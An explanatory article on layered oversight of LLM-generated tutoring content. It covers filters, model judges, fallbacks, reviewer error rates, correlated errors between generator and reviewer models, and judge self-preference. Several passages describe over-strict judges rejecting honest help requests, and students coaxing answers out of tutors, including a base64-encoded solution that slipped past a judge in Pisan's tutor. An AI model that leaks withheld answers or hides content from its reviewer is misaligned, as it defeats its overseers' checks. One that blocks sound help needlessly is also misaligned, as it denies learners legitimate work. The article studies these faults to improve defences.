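# Layered oversight of educational content written by language models

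## How an oversight layer sits between a language model and the learner

A large language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces new text in answer to a written request. Teachers and companies use such models to write lessons, quiz questions, hints and whole tutoring conversations. The text a model first produces, called the raw output, may contain a mistake, suit a much older reader, or give away an answer the student should have worked out. Many developers therefore treat it as a draft and put an oversight layer between the draft and the reader. The layer includes everything that acts on the draft before display: fixed rules, classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "safe" and "unsafe"), other language models that judge the draft, rewriting steps and human reviewers. Learners and teachers see only the resulting text, called the released output.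 Developers often keep the layer separate from the model that writes, because the draft may not follow the instructions given to that model.

### One hint, from request to display

Suppose an eleven-year-old has to add 1/2 and 1/3, types 2/5 and presses the help button. The student has added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. *MalruleLib* (2026), a catalogue of the faulty rules that students follow in mathematics, includes this one. *Sharing a unit, measuring a length* (Tariel-Adam, 2026) discusses the wider pattern, called whole-number bias, in which pupils apply the properties of whole numbers to fractions, where they no longer hold.

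The platform sends the generator the question, the student's answer and an instruction to give a first hint. The generator is the language model together with its prompt and any reference material. It returns a draft: "Not quite. You need a common denominator. Change the fractions to 3/6 and 2/6, then add them to get 5/6." The arithmetic is right, and the diagnosis probably is too. The draft then goes to an automated reviewer, a program or model that judges it against stated criteria and returns a verdict, often with a reason. This reviewer checks the draft against the correct answer on file, finds that it contains 5/6, and rejects the draft for giving the answer away.

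An oversight layer can do four things with a draft. It can pass the text unchanged, which would be a mistake here. It can filter the text out and show a safe fallback message prepared in advance, such as "Compare your answer with 1/2. Is it larger or smaller?" This gives the student a way to find the error alone, because 2/5 is less than 1/2 and adding a positive number to 1/2 cannot make it smaller. It can rewrite the draft, either by keeping only the remark about a common denominator or by sending the draft back to the generator with the reviewer's reason attached. The programming tutor in *EduGuard* (2026) allows one such retry before it refuses and offers guidance instead. Or it can flag the draft for a person. Some flags only alert a teacher while the hint goes out, so a flag protects the student who asked only if it holds the text back until somebody decides.

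Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, writes the simplest version as a switch:

- released output = the draft, if every required check passes;
- released output = the fallback, if any check fails.

Kadir's switch "fails closed", meaning that the student gets the fallback if a check crashes or returns an error. The system also logs the draft, the reviewer's reasons and the final text, so that someone can later trace a bad hint to the generator, a check that missed it, or the fallback itself. Because fallbacks are written before the conversation begins, they cannot respond to much of what the student does in it.

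### Live tutoring and prepared material

In live tutoring the student is waiting, and every check adds to the wait. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) found that when AI tutors taught mathematics, faster replies correlated with more messages from the student, but it did not show that speed was the cause. Khan Academy, the non-profit behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, has run experiments on reply speed. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) explains that Khanmigo first screens the student's message, then runs a separate program to check the student's mathematics, and then uses the result to write a reply. These steps come before the draft, so they fall outside the oversight layer as defined here, but they also add to the wait. Students and teachers complained of delay. When the developers told the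 maths checker to be brief, the time to a full reply fell by 32.7% and the number of turns per conversation rose by about 5%.

A human reviewer is slower by orders of magnitude, unless one is already on duty. In *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 82 students on a programming course received AI hints that took about 20 seconds to arrive. Students who found a hint unhelpful could pass the question to an instructor. The instructor's answer came after 13.5 hours on average, although it took only about 18 minutes once the request was open. Students rated 146 hints unhelpful and escalated 16 of them. The instructor stepped in only after the student had read the hint. To have a person check hints beforehand, a platform must keep tutors at their screens while students work. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi, 2025) reports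 a trial of this kind in British schools, where a tutor approved, edited or replaced every message.

Experts can review quiz questions and stored hints before students need them, so the review can take days, involve several people, and reject many drafts. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (Vanacore, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which experts discarded between 25% and 47% of the hints GPT-3.5 had written, depending on the topic. In another project, GPT-4 reviewed its own hints before use and marked 14% as inaccurate or wrong for the age group, and human reviewers then found no further errors. Both models are long out of date, so these rates are no guide to the quality of current drafts. But a hint bank is still usable if reviewers reject a quarter of its drafts, whereas the same rejection rate in a live chat would give the student a fallback response to one in four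 requests.

### Reviewing items and supervising the system

People can inspect each text or monitor how the whole system behaves. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines the usual terms. "Human-in-the-loop" means human intervention in every decision cycle, which the Commission thought "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". "Human-on-the-loop" means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and can monitor it in operation. Usage has since loosened. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026), which presents a design for healthcare instructions, uses "human-in-the-loop" for reviewing only the items that automatic checks have flagged. In the same design, supervisors track the rate of alerts and escalations over time.

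Khan Academy's model judges belong to supervision. They score conversations to compare versions of the tutor, and do not screen messages before students see them. Some problems show up only at this level. Udeshi and colleagues found that after each fix to stop the tutor giving answers away, students soon learned new ways to coax them out, and part of the gain disappeared. The value of reviewing every item, which seems a stricter check, depends on whether the reviewer reads the text and can change it or only signs off on it.

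### Faults peculiar to teaching

A general safety filter looks for violence, abuse and similar content, but a teaching text can be free of all that and still fail. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from *EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which collected 900 conversations that people, mostly students, held with 35 chatbots set up by teachers in higher education. A language model calibrated against the researchers' own labels checked each conversation for 29 kinds of failure.

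Factual errors, the obvious fault, appeared in 10.1% of the conversations. The harm an error does depends partly on whether the student can spot it. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, distinguishes errors that only annoy students, such as marking 0.30€ wrong because the answer key lists 30 cents, from well-phrased false explanations that students have no reason to doubt.

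A true statement may also rest on a misreading of the student's work. Liu and colleagues give the examples of a bot that praises 7 × 8 = 54 and another that rejects a valid proof because it differs from the reference answer. A subtler error is to misread the cause of a mistake. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compares human and model diagnoses of school mathematics dialogues, and reports that the models attributed 61% of procedural slips to a gap in understanding. The sample is too small for a precise rate, but the models erred in the same direction, so their agreement with one another was not evidence that they were right.

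Answer leakage means giving the student the answer, or the decisive step, when the teaching plan calls for withholding it. Kadir also counts a hint that narrows the search so far that the student no longer constructs the key step. Raters apply different standards. Under the rules of *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a tutor who says "20 + 4" to a student working on 2 × 12 has leaked the answer. The criteria in *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) allow a tutor to share the result of a substep where necessary. A hint that stopped at "3/6 and 2/6" would break the stricter rule but might satisfy the looser one. Leakage can also occur in open-ended work, which has no answer key. Ul Haq (2026), in *A pedagogically guided LLM framework for scaffolding human-AI cocreation*, points out that "What if you designed a phone app?", though phrased as a question, supplies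 an idea to a group whose task is to come up with ideas.

A text can be at the wrong level, such as an explanation of division that uses limits when the learner is just starting fractions. Liu and colleagues found that 27.1% of conversations presented too much content at once. Unsuitable content is the fault closest to what ordinary moderation handles, but what counts as unsuitable depends on the reader. Under the British government's product safety standards for England, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, filtering should vary with age, risk and special educational needs, and should remain effective throughout a conversation. Products should also alert staff when a student's words suggest a safeguarding problem.

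Poor pedagogy covers the remaining failures, in which the sentences are correct and suitable but the teaching is bad. The most common failure in the 900 conversations, at 53.8%, was skipping a step that the teacher had prescribed, such as an opening check of what the student knows. Giving too little help is as much a fault as giving too much. One example in Liu and colleagues' codebook is a series of five hints about a definition that the student only needed to look up. Reducing one fault can also increase the other. When the researchers added instructions aimed at the six most common failures, excessive withholding fell from 17.5% to 0.8% of test conversations, but premature full answers rose from 6.0% to 9.8%.

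Whether a sentence is a fault depends on when the student reads it. "Change the fractions to 3/6 and 2/6, then add them to get 5/6" gives away too much as a first hint, but belongs in a worked solution once the student has made an attempt. Vanacore and colleagues read the research as showing that good human tutors begin with indirect cues and become more direct when the student is stuck, and the standards for England prescribe much the same order. Kadir turns this order into five levels of permitted disclosure. For 1/2 + 1/3, the levels might be asking "What would you try next?", asking "Are halves and thirds the same size?", stating the general principle that only parts of equal size can be added, naming the procedure, and giving the full working if a teacher or the platform has authorised it for this problem. A reviewer therefore needs to see the level, the problem and the earlier conversation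 to judge the sentence.

### Measuring a reviewer's mistakes

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a faulty draft that gets through. A false block is a sound draft that the layer rejects or needlessly changes. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer rejects.

When compared with human labels, Khan Academy's judge for mathematical errors missed 41% of the errors and wrongly flagged 5% of sound material. Its judge for answers given away did better, missing 29% and wrongly flagging 3%. For a realistic example, suppose a developer used a judge with the same rates as the mathematical one to screen 1,000 drafts, of which 100 were faulty.

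| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 59 | 41 (false passes) | 100 |
| Sound drafts | 45 (false blocks) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

The judge catches 59 of the 100 faulty drafts. If the fallbacks are sound, faulty texts reach 41 students instead of 100, and 45 students lose a good hint. These results depend heavily on how common faults are. With only 10 faulty drafts in the thousand, the same judge would catch about 6 and block about 50 sound ones, so roughly nine in ten rejections would be mistaken. A judge this weak can still be useful for supervision. Udeshi and colleagues correct their overall percentages for the known error rates, but this correction can't be made for a single message.

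Simple agreement with an expert flatters a lazy reviewer. One that passed everything would agree with the expert on 900 of the 1,000 drafts. Kappa corrects for this by asking how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, observed agreement is (59 + 855) / 1,000 = 0.914. Chance agreement is the probability that both reject, 0.100 × 0.104, plus the probability that both pass, 0.900 × 0.896, which comes to about 0.817. Kappa is therefore about 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewer that passes everything scores 0. Kappa also depends on how common faults are. In the case with 10 faulty drafts, it drops to about 0.17, although the judge has not changed.

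All of these figures depend on someone knowing which drafts are faulty. In *EduWild*, two researchers labelled the same 45 conversations and agreed with a kappa of 0.71. The model judge then reached a kappa of 0.85 against the labels they had settled on together. This figure is higher partly because the researchers had already resolved their disagreements through discussion. Expert answers can also be faulty. Phung and colleagues found that about half of the instructor's replies to escalated questions were wrong or insufficient.

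### Kinds of evidence

Different kinds of research on oversight layers answer different questions. A design study such as Ul Haq's sets out what a layer should check and what happens to a rejected draft, without testing whether it works. Controlled experiments that compare raw and released versions of the same drafts can show what the layer changed in the text, but not what students learned from it. Expert ratings provide catch rates and kappas for automated reviewers, but these apply only to the kinds of fault and the standard of judgment in that sample. Classroom trials can measure learning, but usually only for the generator and reviewers together. Students in the LearnLM trial saw only messages that a tutor had approved, so their results cannot show how much they would have learned from the raw output. Records from production systems show how much reviewers reject or edit at full scale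 and what that costs, but usually lack a comparison group to show what would have happened without the reviewers.

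## Why generation and review are kept separate

An oversight layer adds delay and cost to every message, so it has to do something that a better prompt for the generator cannot. Developers give five reasons for thinking that it does. It is hard to get hints that are correct, friendly and free of answers from a single prompt. A reviewer can have information and tools that the generator lacks. Engineers can tune and test each part alone, and they can use logged verdicts to find where a failure arose. Students also cannot talk the system out of a decision that it makes outside the conversation. The main objection is that the reviewer, often another language model, may make the same mistakes as the generator.

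### One prompt with several jobs

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two university courses on data structures. Pisan argues that one prompt cannot reliably make a model be warm, stay factually grounded, teach through questions and withhold solutions, because these goals interfere when a student pushes for the answer. If the student adding 1/2 and 1/3 writes, "I've tried three times, please just tell me," the kind reply would be to give the answer, 5/6, which the tutor is supposed to withhold. The generator also needs the answer to judge the student's attempts, so it always has the text it must withhold.

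There is some evidence that a model can give good teaching support without being correct. Gupta et al. (2025) found that 90% of algebra tutoring dialogues gave good teaching support, but only 56.6% were correct throughout. Today's models are much better at mathematics, so the size of that gap is out of date. The conflict between instructions is harder to dismiss. Liu and colleagues found that their added instructions reduced excessive withholding but led to more premature answers.

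Neither result proves that a single prompt must fail. All of Pisan's test runs included the outside checks, so they cannot show how often the prompt would have failed without them.

### The trial behind the case for withholding

Pisan's argument starts from a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. The trial included nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. The researchers assigned each class to one of three conditions for four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum.

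In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which each question closely resembled a practice problem. The groups differed only in what they could use during practice. One group had textbooks and notes. Another had GPT Base, a chat window running GPT-4 with a short instruction to help the student through the problem. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and chat window with a much longer prompt.

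| | Practice score, from 0 to 1 | Exam score, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| GPT Base, compared with textbooks | +0.137 (48% higher) | −0.054 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor, compared with textbooks | +0.361 (127% higher) | −0.004 (no clear difference) |

The exam estimate for GPT Tutor has a standard error of 0.013, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%. Students misjudged their own learning. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had.

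The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, prints both prompts. The GPT Tutor prompt told the model to ask for the student's work first, to begin with as little information as possible, and "in no circumstances" to provide the full solution. For each problem, it also included the correct solution, common mistakes, and how to respond to them, all written by teachers. GPT-4 needed the solutions because it often got the problems wrong without them. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time.

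The trial supports guarding what a tutor tells students, but it didn't test a separate review layer, because no second program read GPT Tutor's drafts. A prompt of about a page removed most of the measured harm, which, if anything, supports the view that a good prompt is enough. GPT Tutor both withheld answers and had teachers' solutions, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they had tested "one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering".

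In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer. They scored lower in practice on problems where its reasoning was more often wrong, but the trial found no clear sign that they scored lower on the matching exam questions. This is consistent with students copying answers without taking in the explanations, whether or not those were correct. If so, a reviewer that caught only factual errors would not have stopped the copying, which was the main cause of the harm.

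*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, which Sungu also worked on, with more than 6,000 American middle-school students. AI support helped students recover from mistakes during practice. On a test a week later, students who had AI help and also had to show mastery before moving on had the most encouraging result, but their gain was only marginally significant. The mastery rule is separate from the language model, but it controls students' progress and does not review text, so this trial also did not test the value of a reviewer.

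### Tools, separate tuning and logged reasons

A reviewer can test a draft against facts that the generator did not have. *CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes multiple-choice questions about Python code and another, the Validator, judges each question on seven criteria. Both can call a calculator, but only the Validator can run the code to find out what it prints.

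Six experienced programming teachers then reviewed 288 questions together with the Validator's verdicts. By their judgment, 12 questions marked a wrong option as correct, and the Validator had caught 8 of these. It did much worse on the wrong options, or distractors, which should reflect mistakes that students make. It passed 45 questions with weak distractors and caught at most 13 others. A program can run code, but it has no comparable way to test whether a distractor would tempt a beginner. The teachers saw each verdict before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards agreement, and 12 faulty answer keys are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely.

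Duan and colleagues also chose their writing and checking models separately, from the same four candidates. They picked GPT-4.1 to write for its balance of accuracy, novelty and speed, and GPT-5-mini to check because it found errors most reliably. They do not report how one model would have done in both roles.

Pisan's test runs show why a log is useful. Each run had only about two dozen turns and used scripted students, some honestly stuck and others trying to extract solutions. In the first run, the tutor appeared both too strict and too lax. The judge, a small language model, sent back 43% of the replies to honest students. A stronger model that audited the results found that only 54% of turns stayed within the permitted level of help.

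Half of these apparent violations were the auditor's mistake. It had not received the course material the tutor was citing, so it treated genuine citations as unsupported. Extra information helps a reviewer, and missing information can cause systematic errors. The true compliance rate was about 77%. It rose to 96% after some repairs, but the judge still sent back 43% of honest replies. The system had stored the judge's verdicts without reasons.

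Once the system logged why replies were rejected, the causes were easy to find. Two-thirds of the rejected replies cited sources that did not exist. The generator's instructions required it to base every claim about the course on retrieved material, and when the search found nothing relevant, it invented a source. The rest showed code where the rules forbade it, because the system had classed a student's faulty program as an ordinary question. By the last run, the judge rejected no honest replies and the auditor found no violations.

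These final scores do not predict how the tutor will do with real students, because Pisan tuned it on the same small set of scripts. The repairs are more informative. Several changed the generator's instructions, including the one that stopped it from inventing citations, a fault the separate judge had found.

### Decisions that a student cannot argue with

A student who writes "my TA said it is fine" is trying to persuade the generator. In Pisan's tutor, that message cannot directly influence the limit on help or the judge's review. Ordinary code sets the limit without reading the student's words, and the judge receives the limit, the draft and the retrieved sources, but not the student's message.

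The message can still influence the judge indirectly, because the generator reads it and then writes the draft that the judge reads. In logs from real use, somebody had persuaded the model to write the solution in base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. Pisan's system now uses a fixed program to decode such strings before the judge is involved. The program still misses some leaks, such as a solution in plain prose or in another programming language.

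Hiding the student's message from the judge also has a drawback. Without the student's answer of 2/5, the judge cannot check whether a hint misreads the mistake, though it can still detect the correct answer, 5/6, in the draft. Because withholding the conversation protects the check for answer leakage but severely weakens the check on diagnosis, a system that needs both should give them different inputs. It could, for example, pass the student's answer to the diagnostic check as data, without the student's pleading.

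### What a shared blind spot costs

Separating review from generation helps less if the reviewer misses the generator's mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, a reviewer that catches 80% of faulty drafts and rejects 5% of sound ones will stop 80 faulty drafts and 45 sound ones. Of the 875 drafts it releases, 20 (2.3%) are faulty.

Now suppose the reviewer shares the generator's weaknesses and cannot detect 50 of the 100 faults. It still catches 40 of the other 50 (80%), and the remaining 60 get through.

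| | Faulty drafts released | Sound drafts released | Faulty share of released drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Reviewer that can detect every kind of fault | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Reviewer blind to half the faults | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
| Two reviewers with the same blind spot | 52 | 812 | 6.0% |

The bottom row assumes that the two reviewers make independent errors outside their shared blind spot. Adding the second reviewer removes 8 more faulty drafts, but also 43 more sound ones. Without any blind spot, the two reviewers would have let through only 4 faults.

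A developer who tests the reviewer only on errors that people planted by hand can easily miss its weakness on the generator's own errors. The reviewer may catch 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the generator's. The test has to use faulty drafts from the generator whose work the reviewer will check.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models make the same errors more often than chance would produce. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. In a further test that used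 one model's answers as the key for grading the others, models weaker than the grader scored too high, because wrong answers that matched the grader's own were marked correct.

These models are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors when it compared general language models with another kind of automated judge. Even when set to high effort, the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one rival system. Some of this overlap may come from the human labels, since raters disagreed on some items and a judge that disagrees with a doubtful label is not necessarily wrong.

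A common remedy is to take the reviewer from a different model family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, on tasks from school mathematics to Sudoku. It measured verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that were correct before checking. In the example above, the gain is 7.7 percentage points without the blind spot and 3.4 with it. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when the reviewer was another model from the same family, and largest when the reviewer came from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers written by themselves or by another model in their family.

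Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, are less optimistic about changing families. They studied pairs of models that judge the same fixed claims, and wrote the chance that both accept a false one as

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the error rates of the two models on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With ρ = 0, the errors are independent and the right-hand term disappears.

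Pairing models from different families reduced ρ, the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 on average, but the benefit may be small. If both models wrongly accept 20% of false claims, they share an error on 9.8% of false claims at the higher correlation and on 8.2% at the lower one. Halving one model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers the shared rate to 6.3%. The measured difference was even smaller, with rates of 8.9% across families and 9.8% within them. When the models' judgments were read another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse. These family comparisons come from probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. An oversight layer would use verdicts that a model writes out, and those might behave differently.

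The two results can be reconciled because Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when a model checked itself, whereas Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of distinct models. A developer has good reason not to use the generator as the only reviewer of its own work, but the reviewer's accuracy on the task probably matters more than which company made it.

### Models that judge or correct their own text

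Self-preference is a separate problem from shared error, because a judge may favour its own writing even when nothing in it is wrong. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names made the gap slightly smaller, so hiding them does little to prevent self-preference.

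The results were more mixed when the same judges scored the answers against five criteria. Four judges were clearly generous to their own text, two were close to neutral, and two scored their own text lower than the other judges did. An oversight layer that passes or fails one draft against written criteria is closer to scoring than to ranking, so self-preference is a greater danger where a system picks the best of several drafts. Ansari and colleagues have not finished comparing the models' judgments with doctors' judgments, so the results show only how the models differ from one another.

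In a task closer to teaching, the effect was small. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that judges from two model families chose their own family's feedback 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points more often than other judges did. Judges from a third family chose theirs 2.8 points less often.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes research from 2023 and 2024 which found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and that some earlier successes had depended on access to the correct answers. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) added a possible explanation by showing that models missed errors in their own text that they corrected when the text came from outside. For Claude Sonnet 4, this shortfall was 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error often prompted a correction,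 so the models were able to correct these errors but did not do so unprompted.

Stav and colleagues tested five newer models and found that a second pass now helps on some tasks. It worked best on logic puzzles in which a model can check each condition in turn. On these, DeepSeek V3.1 went from 79% to 93% correct, and second passes turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. The highest rate was 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a harder set of reasoning questions. The second pass corrected 12.75% of the answers there, so accuracy fell slightly.

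This suggests that a tutor's generator can usefully recheck whether 1/2 equals 3/6. It is harder to write explicit conditions for whether a hint gives away too much, and Stav and colleagues did not test open-ended writing.

A simple compromise is to use the same model in a new session, where it sees the draft but not the conversation that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. The study measured F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than a second review in the original session (21.7%) but not clearly better than a single review there (27.1%). No method found more than 29% of the planted errors, though the scoring counted an error as found only if the report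 matched its location and description closely enough. A fresh session seems a sensible default, but these results are weak evidence for separating generation from review.

### The case for a better generator

Some developers prefer to improve the generator. One approach, which Pisan associates with Google's LearnLM, trains a model to follow explicit teaching instructions. Expert raters preferred the resulting model to strong general models. Another approach, SocraticLM, trains a model to teach by asking questions. Pisan keeps the teaching rules outside the model, where people can inspect and change them without retraining it.

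The case for improving the generator is stronger than advocates of oversight tend to admit. In the worked example, the layer reduces the share of faulty hints from 10% to 2.3% but blocks 45 good hints. A generator with a raw fault rate of 2.3% would achieve the same result without losing any good hints. If the reviewer has the blind spot, a raw fault rate of 6.6% is enough to match the layer. As the generator improves, the same reviewer also blocks more sound drafts for each fault it catches. With 10 faulty drafts in 1,000, it catches 8 and blocks about 50 sound ones. That may still be worthwhile if the faults are dangerous and the fallback is good, but it is hard to justify if the fault is clumsy wording.

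Better generators may also leave less for a model judge to find. Lu and colleagues found that the strongest reasoning models in their study gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. These models already checked their work while solving a problem, in 96% of answers for the Qwen3 family and 73% for DeepSeek's. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their errors, so the faults that remain may be the ones another strong model is most likely to miss.

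This objection is much weaker against checks that don't rely on a language model's judgment. A few lines of code can look for 5/6 in a first hint with little computation, and they won't repeat the generator's errors about fractions. The same goes for running a program to see what it prints. The objection is also weak against a check that limits help during exams, because even a skilled generator can't infer that a student is sitting an exam unless it is told. The case for using a second model to judge tone, diagnosis or the quality of a hint is weaker, and it depends on how that model performs on the generator's actual mistakes.

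## Designs that filter, rewrite or flag each draft

Published tutors tend to combine a short program, which checks for faults that code can recognise, with a language model, which checks for faults that depend on meaning. They differ most in what they do when a draft fails a check. A quiz validator can discard a bad question. In live tutoring, Kadir's release rule sends the fallback at once, while other designs try to fix the draft first.

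### An early filter for solution code

*CodeHelp* (Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues, 2023) described an assistant for programming courses that removed solution code from its drafts. In an earlier test, 99% of GPT-3.5's replies to 150 help requests from students contained solution code.

A student filled in a form with the programming language, the code, any error message and a question. The software added an instruction not to include example code, and a model wrote two drafts. A program scored each draft on whether it contained a code block or a term the instructor had banned, and kept the better one. If that draft still had a code block, another model rewrote the text without it, because simply deleting the block might have left references to missing code. In parallel, a model checked whether the student had given enough information. If not, the software showed a request for clarification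 above the reply.

Rewriting needed a stronger model than drafting. The developers found no prompt that made the cheaper model remove code reliably, but the more expensive one did so in nearly all cases. A query cost about $0.002 in total with these models, which are now obsolete.

In 2023, a course with 52 students used CodeHelp for 12 weeks. Of the 45 students who answered a survey, 80% agreed that it had helped them complete their work and 63% that it had helped them learn. Early in the course, CodeHelp sometimes suggested methods that the class had not yet covered. The developers added the list of banned terms while the course was running, which largely solved the problem. The instructor, who was one of the developers, reported that CodeHelp did not give answers away, but nobody measured how often it did.

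One of the published examples suggests that a measurement would have been useful. A student had tried to delete a character from a word with remove(), which does not work on text in Python. The filter checked the format of the reply and let it through because it contained no code block, but an ordinary sentence in the reply told the student to use replace() instead and gave the exact expression.

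### A limit on help for every message

Pisan's tutor treats the amount of help as something that software can set in advance and check afterwards. It divides help into eight rungs, from H0 to H7. Suppose a student's loop reads one item past the end of a list, because it tests for "less than or equal to" where it should test for "less than". The rungs might then look like this:

| Rung | Help allowed | Example |
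|---|---|---|
| H0 | Encouragement only | "You're close. Keep going." |
| H1 | Restating the problem | "So the loop should visit each item once, but it crashes at the end?" |
| H2 | Pointing to a concept or slide | "Look again at how the positions in a list are numbered." |
| H3 | A leading question about the next step | "What is the value of i on the last pass?" |
| H4 | The approach in words, without code | "Trace the first and last passes by hand, and compare each position with the length of the list." |
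| H5 | A worked example of a different problem | A complete loop that prints a word backwards |
| H6 | An outline with the key lines left blank | "Start i at 0. While ____, add item i to the total." |
| H7 | The full solution | The corrected program |

Before the generator writes anything, ordinary code works out the highest rung allowed for this message. It starts from the student's recorded mastery of the topic and allows higher rungs when mastery is weaker, so that capable students have to do more for themselves. If the question touches several topics, the code uses the student's weakest one.

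Other rules then adjust the result. A student who shows faulty code and asks for help gets a ceiling of at least H4, because a lower one may rule out any real debugging hint. An exam in progress on the topic lowers the ceiling almost to nothing. An instructor can switch on full solutions, but not for a topic currently being examined. Restrictions for bad conduct apply last, so no other rule can lift them. Demanding the answer does not by itself lower the ceiling.

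The student's message can affect the ceiling even though this code does not read the message. A small model first labels the message's intent, its topics and whether it includes an attempt at code, and the H4 minimum depends on that last label. A student could therefore raise a low ceiling by pasting in some code, but only to a rung that still forbids code in the reply.

The software turns the ceiling into instructions and adds them to the generator's prompt. Most of that prompt stays the same from turn to turn. It is about 160,000 characters long and draws on several hundred lecture transcripts so the tutor sounds like the course's instructor. Another small model suggests one teaching move, such as asking the student for a prediction. It can change how a reply opens but cannot raise the ceiling.

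### Detector, judge and second draft

A program first checks the draft for blocks of text that resemble C++, the language in which students might expect a solution. In lenient mode, it allows short snippets and fill-in-the-blank outlines. When the ceiling forbids code, a strict mode removes even the opening line of a function. The program replaces a forbidden block with a prepared line in the tutor's voice and leaves the rest of the message unchanged.

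A language model then checks the draft, but only on risky turns: when the conversation concerns code and the ceiling allows none, when an exam is under way, or when the intent label suggests that the student is trying to get round the rules. It returns "allow", "revise" or "block", along with the relevant rule and a one-sentence reason. After a "revise", the generator is told which rule the draft broke and writes one more. If the second draft sets off the code detector, the student gets a prepared message that points to something useful.

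This design may have a gap. As Pisan describes the sequence, the code detector decides whether the second draft is good enough, and it would miss an answer given in plain words. A stronger model re-examines the risky turns each night and could find such a leak, but only after the student had read it.

Pisan prefers a revision to a refusal because a student who is refused too often may go back to an ordinary chatbot, which will give the answer. The tutor therefore has to pass a test for needless strictness as well as one for leaks. The judge may send back at most 5% of replies to honest requests for help, and at least 95% of all turns must stay within the ceiling. Two further criteria require that no solution code reach the student in a set of hostile tests, and that no student pass an exam through manipulation or a grading fault.

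### Tuning the tutor on scripted students

Automated tests could check the last two criteria after every change. The first two needed the live model, so Pisan measured them in the runs with scripted students, which cost less than a dollar each.

| Run | Honest replies sent back | Turns within the ceiling | Main repairs since the run before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | About 77% (first reported as 54%) | – |
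| 2 | 43% | 96% | Auditor sees the tutor's sources; strict code detector; H4 minimum for students who show code |
| 3 | 0% | 96% | Tutor cites only sources it has retrieved; H4 minimum covers every question about code |
| Final | 0% | 100% | Low rungs may not name the bug; general facts need no source |

Only some of these repairs addressed the auditor's missing sources or the tutor's invented ones. The strict detector dealt with the function headings and outlines with blanks that the generator had written under pressure, which were short enough to pass the lenient mode. The judge had been enforcing the policy correctly, but the policy gave a confident student with a bug such a low ceiling that any useful hint exceeded it. The H4 minimum corrected that policy.

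Once its replies no longer contained code, the generator began to give answers away in words. It told a student that the program used "less than or equal" where it needed "less than". This is much the same fault as in the CodeHelp example, and a search for code would not find it. Pisan changed the instructions for low rungs so that the tutor points to the area of the problem and asks one question.

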